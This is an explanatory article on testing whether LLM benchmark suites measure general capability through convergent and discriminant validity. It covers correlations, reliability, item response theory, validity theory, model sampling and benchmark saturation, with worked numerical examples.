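# Convergent and Discriminant Validity as Tests of Whether a Benchmark Suite Measures General AI Capability

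## What it means for benchmark scores to measure a capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Many benchmarks test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and give each model a score, usually the percentage of tasks it got right. People tend to read a high score on maths problems as a sign that the model can do mathematics, and high scores across many subjects as a sign of general ability.

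Convergent and discriminant validity are two checks on that kind of interpretation. Psychologists developed them in the 1950s for psychological tests, and AI researchers have recently begun to use them. Convergent validity means that measures of the same ability correlate strongly. Discriminant validity means that measures of different abilities correlate less strongly than measures of the same ability. Both checks need a benchmark suite, which is a set of benchmarks whose scores are interpreted together as evidence about a model.

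### From "scored 80%" to "can do mathematics"

Suppose a model answers 80 of the 100 questions on a maths benchmark correctly. To say that the model can do mathematics is a much larger claim, because it covers an enormous number of questions that nobody has put to the model, many of them in formats nobody has tried. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers care whether a system can do the mathematics in a tax return or an insurance price, and not really about its result on any particular maths benchmark.

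A model's score on a maths benchmark can depend on more than its mathematical ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examine GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the stored one. To earn that point, the model also has to read the question properly and get the arithmetic right. Models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same type, probably because GSM8K questions, or close copies, were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still judge the benchmark generally valid for grade-school maths, but they worry about readers who treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

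How far a claim goes beyond the evidence depends partly on what it is about. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that accurately solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The claim that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions is easy to test by giving it those questions. But no list of questions would settle whether it has reached human-expert mathematical reasoning, because mathematical reasoning is a construct, an attribute that people infer from scores because they cannot observe it directly. A capability in the everyday sense ("reasons well", "knows science") is nearly always a construct. Constructs can still be real, but every score mixes some signal from the construct with the quirks of a particular test.

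Using several benchmarks helps because each has its own quirks, and what they share should stand out. Kearns appeals to the law of large numbers, by which errors average out over enough separate measurements. But this works only if the errors are independent, and benchmarks have a lot in common. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. If a model loses points on ten benchmarks because it formats its answers badly, averaging the ten scores doesn't remove that error. It therefore matters how the scores agree and what they agree with.

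### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random measurement error. If a model would get 80% right over an endless supply of similar questions, its score on a random draw of 100 questions will typically differ from that figure by about 4 percentage points, and on a draw of 25 by about 8. Suppose the long-run scores of the models being compared have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the random error is about the same for all of them. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so the 100-question version has a reliability of 144 / (144 + 16) = 0.90. The 25-question version has a reliability of 144 / (144 + 64) = 0.69, which means that nearly a third of the variation in its scores is noise.

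A reliable score can still be wrong in the same way every time. For example, a mistaken answer key penalises the same correct answers on every run, which reduces validity without affecting reliability. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity is therefore a property of the interpretation, so the same score of 80% can be good evidence about school maths and poor evidence about reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct.

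Many benchmark papers lack statistical comparisons or evidence of construct validity. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, which could be just an argument that the tasks resemble real work. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others aimed at something similar, which is the first step in testing convergent validity.

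### Agreement across models

Two benchmarks agree across a group of models if the models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Here are percentage scores for five invented models on three invented benchmarks.

| Model | Algebra | Proofs | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 14 | 58 |
| C | 60 | 25 | 82 |
| D | 70 | 21 | 62 |
| E | 80 | 40 | 78 |

The Pearson correlation is calculated from each model's distance above or below the average. On Algebra (average 60), the distances are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. On Proofs (average 22), they are −12, −8, 3, −1 and 18. The numerator is the sum of the products of each model's two distances, which is 670. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances, √(1,000 × 542), or about 736. Dividing gives a correlation of 0.91. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising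 straight line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line.

The Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of scores. From worst to best, the models rank A, B, C, D, E on Algebra. The order on Proofs is the same except that C and D are swapped, so the Spearman correlation is 0.90.

| Pair | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra and Proofs | 0.91 | 0.90 |
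| Algebra and Geography | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Proofs and Geography | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Proofs is far harder than Algebra, but neither correlation reflects this. Two benchmarks can rank models almost identically even when scores are in the 60s on one and in the 20s on the other.

The Pearson and Spearman correlations are close here, but they can differ more. If model E had scored 90 on Proofs instead of 40, the order of the models would be the same and Spearman would stay at 0.90, but Pearson would drop to 0.80 because one point would lie far from the line. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses Spearman, while the earlier studies of language-model abilities that Kearns reviews report Pearson, so their figures are not directly comparable.

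Five models are also far too few for real use. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 5 give a Spearman correlation of 0.90 or higher with Algebra, so two unrelated benchmarks would agree this well by chance about one time in 24.

### Why both criteria are necessary

Kearns explains the two criteria with real benchmarks. MATH and FrontierMath are both meant to measure mathematical skill, so convergent validity requires that models above average on MATH tend to be above average on FrontierMath. Discriminant validity requires that MATH correlate less well with a quiz on geography or history. If it correlates just as well, there are no grounds for saying that the two maths benchmarks measure anything mathematical, because they might measure "benchmark performance" in general. The invented suite meets both criteria: Algebra and Proofs correlate at 0.91, and neither correlates with Geography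 above 0.60. The correlation with Geography doesn't have to be zero, and it would be odd if even abilities this different had nothing in common.

If only the geography scores change, to 55, 64, 70, 76 and 80 for models A to E, Algebra and Proofs still correlate at 0.91, so convergence is as good as before. But Geography now correlates at 0.99 with Algebra and 0.87 with Proofs, so the 0.91 is no longer much evidence that Algebra and Proofs measure mathematical ability. Anything that raises all three scores together would produce it, such as model size, skill at following the answer format, or training data that included all three tests. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) states the general rule that agreement among measures is evidence of a construct only to the extent that discriminant evidence rules out rival explanations.

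Discriminant evidence is just as weak by itself. Suppose Algebra and Proofs correlated at 0.05 and neither correlated with Geography at all. The maths tests would still correlate more with each other than with Geography, but too weakly to suggest that they share an ability. Benchmarks scored by coin toss would also show low correlations between subjects. Convergence can fail for more than one reason. Desai and colleagues note that a weak correlation between two reasoning benchmarks may mean that one or both are invalid, or that they rest on different and equally defensible ideas of reasoning.

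Noise can upset the comparison even when the constructs are in good order. *Tests as Measurements*, a chapter on school testing from the US National Academies, gives the standard example: a computation test should correlate less with a reading test than with another computation test, "other things being equal", and reliability is one of those things. Random error shrinks a correlation by a known factor:

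observed correlation = error-free correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose the error-free correlation is 0.95 between Algebra and Proofs and 0.80 between Algebra and Geography, so the two maths tests are more closely related, as they should be. Algebra and Geography each have a reliability of 0.90, but Proofs is a short, noisy test with a reliability of 0.50. The observed correlations are then 0.64 between Algebra and Proofs and 0.72 between Algebra and Geography. The suite appears to fail, but only because Proofs has too few questions.

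Kearns expects a suite that passes to explain why a model succeeds at certain tasks and to predict how it will do on related tasks it has not been tested on. The original table roughly illustrates the second benefit. A straight line fitted to the five models' scores predicts that a sixth model with 75 on Algebra will score about 32 on Proofs. Algebra accounts for 83% of the variance in Proofs scores but only 10% in Geography scores, so using Algebra to predict Geography is hardly better than guessing the average.

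### Two meanings of "discriminating power"

The word "discrimination" has a second technical meaning, and it turns up in the same papers. It comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from a model's ability and the properties of the question. Specialists call a question an item. The basic curve is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

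Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its item discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, which researchers often set so that the average model is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1, as *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) does for medical questions. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates θ as the value that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. For multiple-choice questions, a common extension adds a floor for lucky guesses. With five options, the floor is about 20% and the chance of success at θ = b rises to 60%.

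An item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with a model's ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example of a question with an *a* of about 2.45. A model half a unit below that question's difficulty has a 23% chance of answering correctly, and a model half a unit above has a 77% chance. If *a* were 0.5, the chances would be 44% and 56%, and the question would barely distinguish the two models.

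*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts a safe response as a correct answer, finds that the fitted discrimination of questions varies roughly tenfold within every benchmark studied. These estimates need careful handling, because when the researchers split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately, the 25 items that appeared most discriminating on AdvBench, one of the safety benchmarks, kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised this to 68%.

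A question has high item discrimination if it separates stronger from weaker models, and a suite has discriminant validity if it separates one construct from another. Kearns uses "discriminating power" for the pattern of correlations in a suite and "discrimination" for the slope of an item's curve. Desai and colleagues use "discrimination" for telling concepts apart. The IRT model they fit gives every question the same slope, so item discrimination plays no part in their results.

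A benchmark suite can have high item discrimination without having discriminant validity. A question discriminates well, or has a steep slope, if the chance of a correct answer rises sharply with whatever ability the benchmark's questions share. That ability could be geography as easily as mathematics. If the Algebra, Proofs and Geography benchmarks in a suite contain only steep questions, each will rank the models sharply, but if all three produce the same ranking, its scores do not separate mathematical ability from geographical ability. Steep questions do help indirectly, because they make scores more reliable when their difficulty suits the models under test. A low correlation between two benchmarks is then less likely to be mere noise.

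## Stating what the suite is supposed to measure

An evaluator who looks at the correlations before stating what the suite is supposed to measure can explain almost any result. If maths and geography scores rise and fall together, the evaluator can say the suite measures general ability, and if they don't, that it distinguishes between the two subjects. Evaluators can avoid this by writing down their claim, and the correlations that would count against it, before they look at the scores.

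In an example from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after being told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, it should correlate with other signs of anxiety, and it does, at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. These low correlations are informative only because ambition was a specific alternative to anxiety.

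Some claims don't need a construct. In the olympiad example from Salaudeen and colleagues, an evaluator who cares only about textbook algebra can make a claim about that alone, without claiming anything about mathematical reasoning.

Benchmark papers often leave their larger claims vague. Bean and colleagues used keywords, a language model and 29 expert reviewers to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language-processing conferences to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. The reviewers nearly always judged that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition (435 responses against 18), which suggests that the problem starts with the definition. The percentages are approximate, because the reviewers agreed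 only moderately on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside these conferences.

### Two claims that both go by "general capability"

"General capability" can mean two different things, and the same correlation can support one and undermine the other.

One claim is that several benchmarks measure the same broad skill, such as mathematical reasoning. This skill covers algebra, geometry, proofs and so on, so it is general, but only within mathematics. For this *maths claim*, the discriminant evidence comes from benchmarks in other subjects, such as geography or law.

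The other claim is that a single capability lies behind every benchmark in the suite. If this *single-capability claim* is true, models that do well at maths should tend to do well at geography too, so a high correlation between the two subjects is no longer a problem. The test of discriminant validity then has to use things other than capability that could affect scores in every subject.

Model size and release date are the most awkward of these. Size usually means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger and newer models tend to do better at everything, so a good measure of capability will correlate with both size and date, but the correlation shouldn't be too strong. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about age. Intelligence tests start with questions that older children answer better, but a question that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would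 be suspect. Likewise, a capability score that correlates at 0.95 with size adds little information beyond the parameter count. A more useful prediction is that scores on different benchmarks still correlate among models of similar size and release date.

Answer format is easier to isolate. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require structured output such as JSON, a text format for data, and a model can produce the right answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately. A formatting test could require models to copy supplied names and dates into a template, which takes almost no knowledge.

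A benchmark's questions may also be in a model's training data. The gap between the model's score on published questions and its score on new questions of the same difficulty roughly measures how much it gained from this. If the models with the biggest gaps also have the highest capability scores, those scores partly reflect exposure to the test.

Safety behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon, depends heavily on what the developer trained the model to do, so a capability score shouldn't rise or fall much with the refusal rate. This holds at least for plainly worded requests, because spotting a disguised request takes some capability. The prediction should name one specific safety behaviour, because benchmarks labelled "safety" do not all measure the same thing.

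### A table of predictions

The thresholds below are illustrations. An evaluator should choose the actual thresholds before seeing the scores and allow for noise, which lowers correlations. "Suite average" means the average score on the maths benchmarks for the maths claim, and on all the benchmarks for the single-capability claim.

| Correlation between | Maths claim | Single-capability claim |
|---|---|---|
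| Two maths benchmarks with different answer formats | 0.80 or higher | 0.60 or higher |
| A maths and a geography benchmark with the same answer format | At least 0.15 below the two maths benchmarks | 0.60 or higher |
| A maths and a geography benchmark, among models of similar size and age | At least 0.15 below two maths benchmarks in the same models | 0.40 or higher |
| Suite average and model size or release date | No prediction | Positive, but weaker than the typical correlation between benchmarks |
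| Suite average and formatting skill | Below 0.40 | Below 0.40 |
| Suite average on new questions and gain from published ones | Between −0.20 and 0.20 | Between −0.20 and 0.20 |
| Suite average and refusal of plainly harmful requests | No prediction | Between −0.20 and 0.20 |

The maths benchmarks in the top row have different formats because if both required a bare number and the geography benchmark was multiple choice, the shared format alone might make the maths scores agree more closely. Psychologists call the full version of this comparison a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

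Cronbach and Meehl give an example that helps interpret the formatting limit. They imagine a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. The squared correlation is 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who defines capability as independent of formatting and accepts a correlation just under 0.40 accepts up to about 16% irrelevant variance from formatting.

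The invented scores for Algebra, Proofs and Geography show that the same results can support one claim and count against the other. In the original version, Algebra and Proofs correlated at 0.91, while Geography correlated at 0.31 with Algebra and 0.60 with Proofs. Leaving aside the tiny sample and assuming suitable formats, these results fit the maths claim but count against the single-capability claim, because 0.31 is well below 0.60. With the altered geography scores, Geography correlated at 0.99 with Algebra and 0.87 with Proofs. The maths claim then fails, while the single-capability claim passes for the top two rows, and its overall result depends on the rest of the table.

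Both claims can also be true. If the maths benchmarks correlated at 0.90 with each other and at 0.65 with geography, they would share something with geography and something more with each other.

### What the table can prove

Suppose every prediction comes true. How much that proves depends on what validity is, and psychologists disagree about this.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of lawful relations that connect constructs to one another and to observations. To say what anxiety is, a psychologist describes what tends to cause it, how it affects people and what occurs with it. Some of the relations must involve observations, or nobody could test them. The table above is a small piece of such a network for mathematical reasoning or general capability. If its predictions hold, the evaluator can keep interpreting the scores as planned,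 but Cronbach and Meehl hold that successful predictions never prove the interpretation correct.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose scores on a maths benchmark and a geography benchmark correlate as strongly as scores on two maths benchmarks do. Perhaps the geography questions involve a lot of calculation, and the benchmark is a poor test of geography. Perhaps mathematical reasoning isn't a separate skill in language models, and the theory is wrong. Or perhaps the evaluator mixed very small models with very large ones, so that differences in size outweighed everything else and the study never tested the claim properly. The evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the correlation alone. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the theory, but they count this as redefining the construct and ask for new data, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit results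 they have already seen.

Messick and the measurement theorist Michael Kane ask whether there is a good argument for interpreting and using a score in a particular way. The table would be one part of that argument. An evaluator would also need evidence that the score is relevant to the purpose and useful in the setting, and Messick adds the social consequences of using it. The purpose can also change what counts as contamination. In Messick's example, heavy reading demands contaminate a test of subject knowledge, but not a test used to predict performance at a job that also requires reading. Similarly, formatting skill contaminates a measure of mathematical reasoning, but if the model's job is to fill in database records, it is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. In that case, the evaluator should remove the formatting row from the table.

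In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden set a simpler and stricter standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A table of correlations can't establish this, because different causes can produce the same correlations. If developers with bigger budgets bought more training data in every subject, their models would do better at maths, geography and law alike, and scores in these subjects would correlate highly even if the abilities were entirely separate. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes the disagreement as being about whether validity is a property of the measuring instrument, as Borsboom and colleagues hold, or of the inferences people draw, as Messick holds.

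### Which account suits language models

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account. The objection to the causal account is that nobody has made clear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behave as if it reasons. Researchers who study models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as particular places or addition, but not for reasoning as a whole.

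Someone who favours the causal account could reply that people should then stop attributing capabilities to language models. Freiesleben thinks this goes too far, because attributing capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. They could also equate a capability with the behaviour itself. But doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another, so this version of the account is no longer causal and leaves only a set of statistical relations, much like a nomological network.

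The objection to Messick and Kane's approach is that it gives evaluators little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane partly agrees, accepting that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a supporting network. Freiesleben accepts that Messick and Kane's approach will matter more once attention moves to the legal and ethical implications of scores.

Freiesleben would begin building a network for reasoning with Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. A reasoning score would combine tasks such as continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. The score should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence in the worked example. The argument for starting with a theory of humans is that people who hear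 that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person.

The theory may not fit language models. Some studies suggest that they can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would contradict the prediction. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning has only begun to develop rigorous ways of validating them. He allows, though, that the theory may need changing for language models. An evaluator who suspects the benchmarks first could keep replacing them until the correlations match the human pattern.

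Borsboom's side has two further objections. One is that relations can seldom pin down a psychological term unambiguously. Freiesleben answers that networks of relations can be much richer for language models than for people, because it is easy to run another benchmark on the same model. This is true, but running more benchmarks doesn't add models, and the trustworthiness of a correlation depends on how many models it is based on and how varied they are.

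The other objection, which Freiesleben quotes from Borsboom and colleagues, is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". But a causal structure, if there is one, will produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary condition. Even this has exceptions, because, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, two tests of one construct can correlate weakly if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. For example, long-windedness could weaken the correlation between two maths benchmarks if one rewards full explanations and the other penalises them.

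The causal objection matters more for the single-capability claim than for the maths claim. Bigger training budgets could explain why scores on all the benchmarks correlate, but they don't easily explain why maths scores correlate more with one another than with geography scores. A rival explanation for that pattern has to involve something particular to the maths benchmarks, such as a shared format or extra training on maths questions.

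### When the scores need not correlate

All these predictions assume that the capability produces the scores. In some measures, the scores instead make up the quantity being measured. Medical staff assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which is the sum of 0, 1 or 2 points for each of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These signs often go together, but the score doesn't require them to. If skin colour and reflexes were uncorrelated, that would be no reason to drop either, because staff need to know both.

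Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox set out the general rule in 1991. If a construct causes the scores, the scores should correlate. If the scores make up the construct, they can correlate positively, negatively or not at all, and removing one changes what the total means.

A company choosing an office assistant might build an index of this second kind. Suppose half of the work is spreadsheets, 30% is email and 20% is scheduling. A model that scores 80, 50 and 40 on these tasks gets 40 + 15 + 8 = 63. Another that scores 50, 80 and 70 gets 25 + 24 + 14 = 63. By this index, the two models are equally useful for the company's work. Whether that is right depends on the weights and the quality of the three tests, not on whether the tests correlate. But the index doesn't help much in predicting how well either model would translate. It also isn't evidence of a single capability, since anyone can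 average any set of scores.

Many benchmarks could be of either kind. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 61.2% of papers described what they measured as a composite. One example is "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what a user intends and producing structured output. These skills could make up the ability by definition, or they could be signs of one underlying ability. To decide which, the evaluator can ask what should happen to the scores if the ability improved. If all of them should rise, they should correlate across models. They don't need to correlate if one score could rise by itself without changing what the total is supposed to mean. This decision also belongs in the written claim, because otherwise an evaluator whose benchmarks turn out not to correlate can call the suite an index and still describe the average as general capability.

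## Choosing models and benchmarks and checking the scores

After writing down the claim, an evaluator must decide which models and benchmarks to include. The choice of models can make two unrelated benchmarks appear to agree, and noise in the scores can hide agreement between two good measures of the same ability. It is best to choose remedies for both problems, along with the thresholds, before looking at any correlations.

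### Mixing old and new models

Suppose half the models in a study are old and half are new, and within each half, scores on a maths benchmark and a geography benchmark correlate at 0.30. If we measure each benchmark's scores in units of their standard deviation within each half, the variance within each half is 1 and the covariance (the average product of a model's distances from the mean on the two benchmarks) is 0.30.

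Now suppose the new models are 3 units better on both benchmarks. The overall average lies midway between the halves, 1.5 units from each. This adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of each benchmark. It adds the same amount to the covariance, because new models tend to be above average on both benchmarks and old models below average on both. For all the models together,

correlation = (0.30 + 2.25) / (1 + 2.25) = 0.78

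Even with no correlation at all within the halves, the pooled figure would be 0.69.

Mixing the two groups can therefore create apparent convergent validity and hide discriminant validity. If two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.60 within each group, their pooled correlation is 0.88. Pooling also shrinks the gap between the maths pair's correlation and the maths–geography pair's from 0.30 to 0.09. The maths claim required a gap of at least 0.15, so it now fails even though the benchmarks haven't changed.

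Too narrow a range of scores lowers correlations. If an evaluator keeps only models with similar scores on one benchmark, and this halves the standard deviation of those scores, a correlation of 0.80 with another benchmark typically falls to about 0.55.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found an extreme example of how the choice of models can change a correlation. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (long reasoning puzzles) had a Spearman correlation of about 0.50 across all 4,576 models. In a subset of 188 models that over-represents well-known ones, it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to a different mix of model sizes, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still 0.32 on the full leaderboard and −0.63 in the subset after they adjusted for it. The selection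 may also have contributed, since the subset contains only models with published scores for each part of the benchmarks.

Whether to restrict the sample depends on the claim. Someone choosing among current models, or asking whether maths is a separate skill from geography, should compare models of similar size released close together, perhaps within a year. A study of progress over several years needs old and new models, but should report the correlations within each period next to the pooled one. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and their findings held in both groups. Splitting by date solves only part of the problem, because each group still mixes small and large models.

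### Correcting for noise

Random error shrank the correlation between Algebra and the short, noisy Proofs benchmark. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without this error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two benchmarks' reliabilities. If two benchmarks with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 correlate at 0.60, the estimate is 0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.80.

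One way to estimate a benchmark's reliability is to run every model twice on the same questions and correlate the two sets of scores. This captures randomness in the models' answers but not the chance involved in which questions the benchmark contains. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) separates the two for a code benchmark by estimating, for each model, the share of variation in pass-or-fail results that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs. The share ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. A model that gets 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. Unlimited reruns would reduce that to only 3.9 points if the share were 0.95, and to 3.1 if it were 0.59.

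Split halves show how much the results depend on which questions the benchmark happens to include. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes dividing the questions at random into two halves, ranking the models on each, correlating the rankings, and averaging the result over 10 random divisions. Each half is noisier than the full benchmark, so the Spearman–Brown formula is then used to estimate the reliability at full length as 2r / (1 + r), where r is the Pearson correlation between the halves. If r is 0.70, the full benchmark has a reliability of about 0.82. Questions about the same passage should stay in the same half, because separating them inflates the correlation.

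Reliability can be very high. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a questionnaire in which models describe themselves had split-half reliabilities of 0.93 or more, and its scores correlated at 0.965 or more between runs. The researchers warn that agreement between runs shows only that the same 25 models answer consistently, not that the questionnaire's structure would hold for other models. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ, so evaluators should estimate it on the models in their own study rather than copy it from a paper that used others.

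If the reliability estimates are too low, the correction is too large, and two different abilities can look identical. This is a particular risk with internal-consistency coefficients, which estimate reliability from how well individual items agree. Items can disagree because they are noisy, but also because they test different things. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports one such coefficient for Claude Haiku 4.5 used as an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for reference verdicts that contained no scoring error. Anyone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would mistake variety in the material for bad grading. If 0.52 were used as the reliability of both benchmarks in the example above, the corrected correlation would be 0.60 / 0.52 = 1.15, which is impossible because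 a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Over-correction also happens when two benchmarks share errors. If a faulty set-up cuts off some models' answers on both, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. Evaluators should therefore report both the observed and corrected correlations, and say which kind of reliability they used in the formula.

### How many independent models there are

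With 30 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.79. With 400, the interval is 0.53 to 0.66. The usual calculation converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models with roughly normal scores. A correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.693, with a standard error of 0.192 for 30 models. The interval on this scale is 0.316 to 1.070, which converts back to 0.31 to 0.79.

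Correcting for attenuation also widens the interval. With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80, the 30-model interval becomes 0.41 to 1.06, even if the reliabilities are exactly right. Thirty models are too few to show much about whether two abilities are distinct.

Most collections contain fewer independent models than entries. Developers and hobbyists fine-tune one base model (train it a little further) into dozens of variants. Many models also have several reasoning settings, which control how long the model works on a problem before answering. These variants share most or all of their training, and they make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often if they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. If 400 entries are near-copies of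 30 base models, the interval should be about as wide as it would be for 30 models. Reasoning settings can also inflate the correlation, because more working time may raise scores in several subjects at once, just as newer models score higher in several subjects.

The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family, at one setting. Desai and colleagues instead keep all 53 of their models and resample by family. They draw 31 families at random from the 31 in the study, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. They include every model from each family drawn, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For a correlation of 0.60, the interval would be 0.39 to 0.75 with 53 independent models and 0.31 to 0.79 with 31. Resampling by family usually gives an interval with a width between these two,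 depending on how similar the models within each family are. The same procedure gives an interval for the difference between two correlations, which the maths claim needs. It doesn't stop a very large family from dominating the estimate, and it treats families as independent even when one was trained on another's outputs.

There is no standard way to discount the number of models for how related they are. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies developers who test many variants privately and publish the best, so that the published score is partly luck. Before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a site where users compare chatbots. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, publishing the best of 27 related variants calls for the same statistical threshold as publishing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely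 the variants' chance errors match. For five fine-tunes of one small model, that match was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark had 8.6% of the questions but caused 91% of the random variation in the average.

### Saturated and defective questions

When nearly every model scores about 97% on a benchmark, there is little variation to correlate with scores on other benchmarks. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score at that level is about 1.7 points. If the models' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the benchmark's reliability is only about 0.26. A low correlation with another benchmark would be almost no evidence that the two measure different abilities.

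Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 text benchmarks. They define a benchmark as saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the best models are merely indistinguishable, they call it stagnated, since a new kind of model might still pull ahead. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

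index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

An index near 1 means the top five are indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on one convention. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top model scores 95% on 400 questions and the fifth scores 92%, the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 questions counted, it is 0.05, which counts as low. When they tried the full count, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore much better supported than the number counted as saturated.

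The index also concerns only the top five models. A benchmark that no longer separates them may still separate small models well, which is one reason *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, rejects any fixed score as a universal threshold. An evaluator should check the spread of scores among the models in the study, as Desai and colleagues did when they dropped benchmarks whose top and median models scored too close together. Ties between neighbours matter less. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 gaps between adjacent models were too small to be statistically convincing, but a model near the top can still be clearly better than one near the bottom.

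Questions that every model gets right can still be informative if the evaluator reads the answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers used questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and kept only the new models' correct solutions. An LLM judge compared these solutions in pairs with those of older models, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict each new model's ability on harder questions. The mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, though that baseline is easy to beat when models keep improving. The method also underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units, compared with a typical error of about half a unit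 in the main test. In a validity study, using the same judge to score every benchmark would also mean that the benchmarks shared a method.

An evaluator using only right-or-wrong scores can remove questions that have the same result for every model, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* does. Removing them doesn't change the correlations between benchmarks, because they add the same amount to every model's total.

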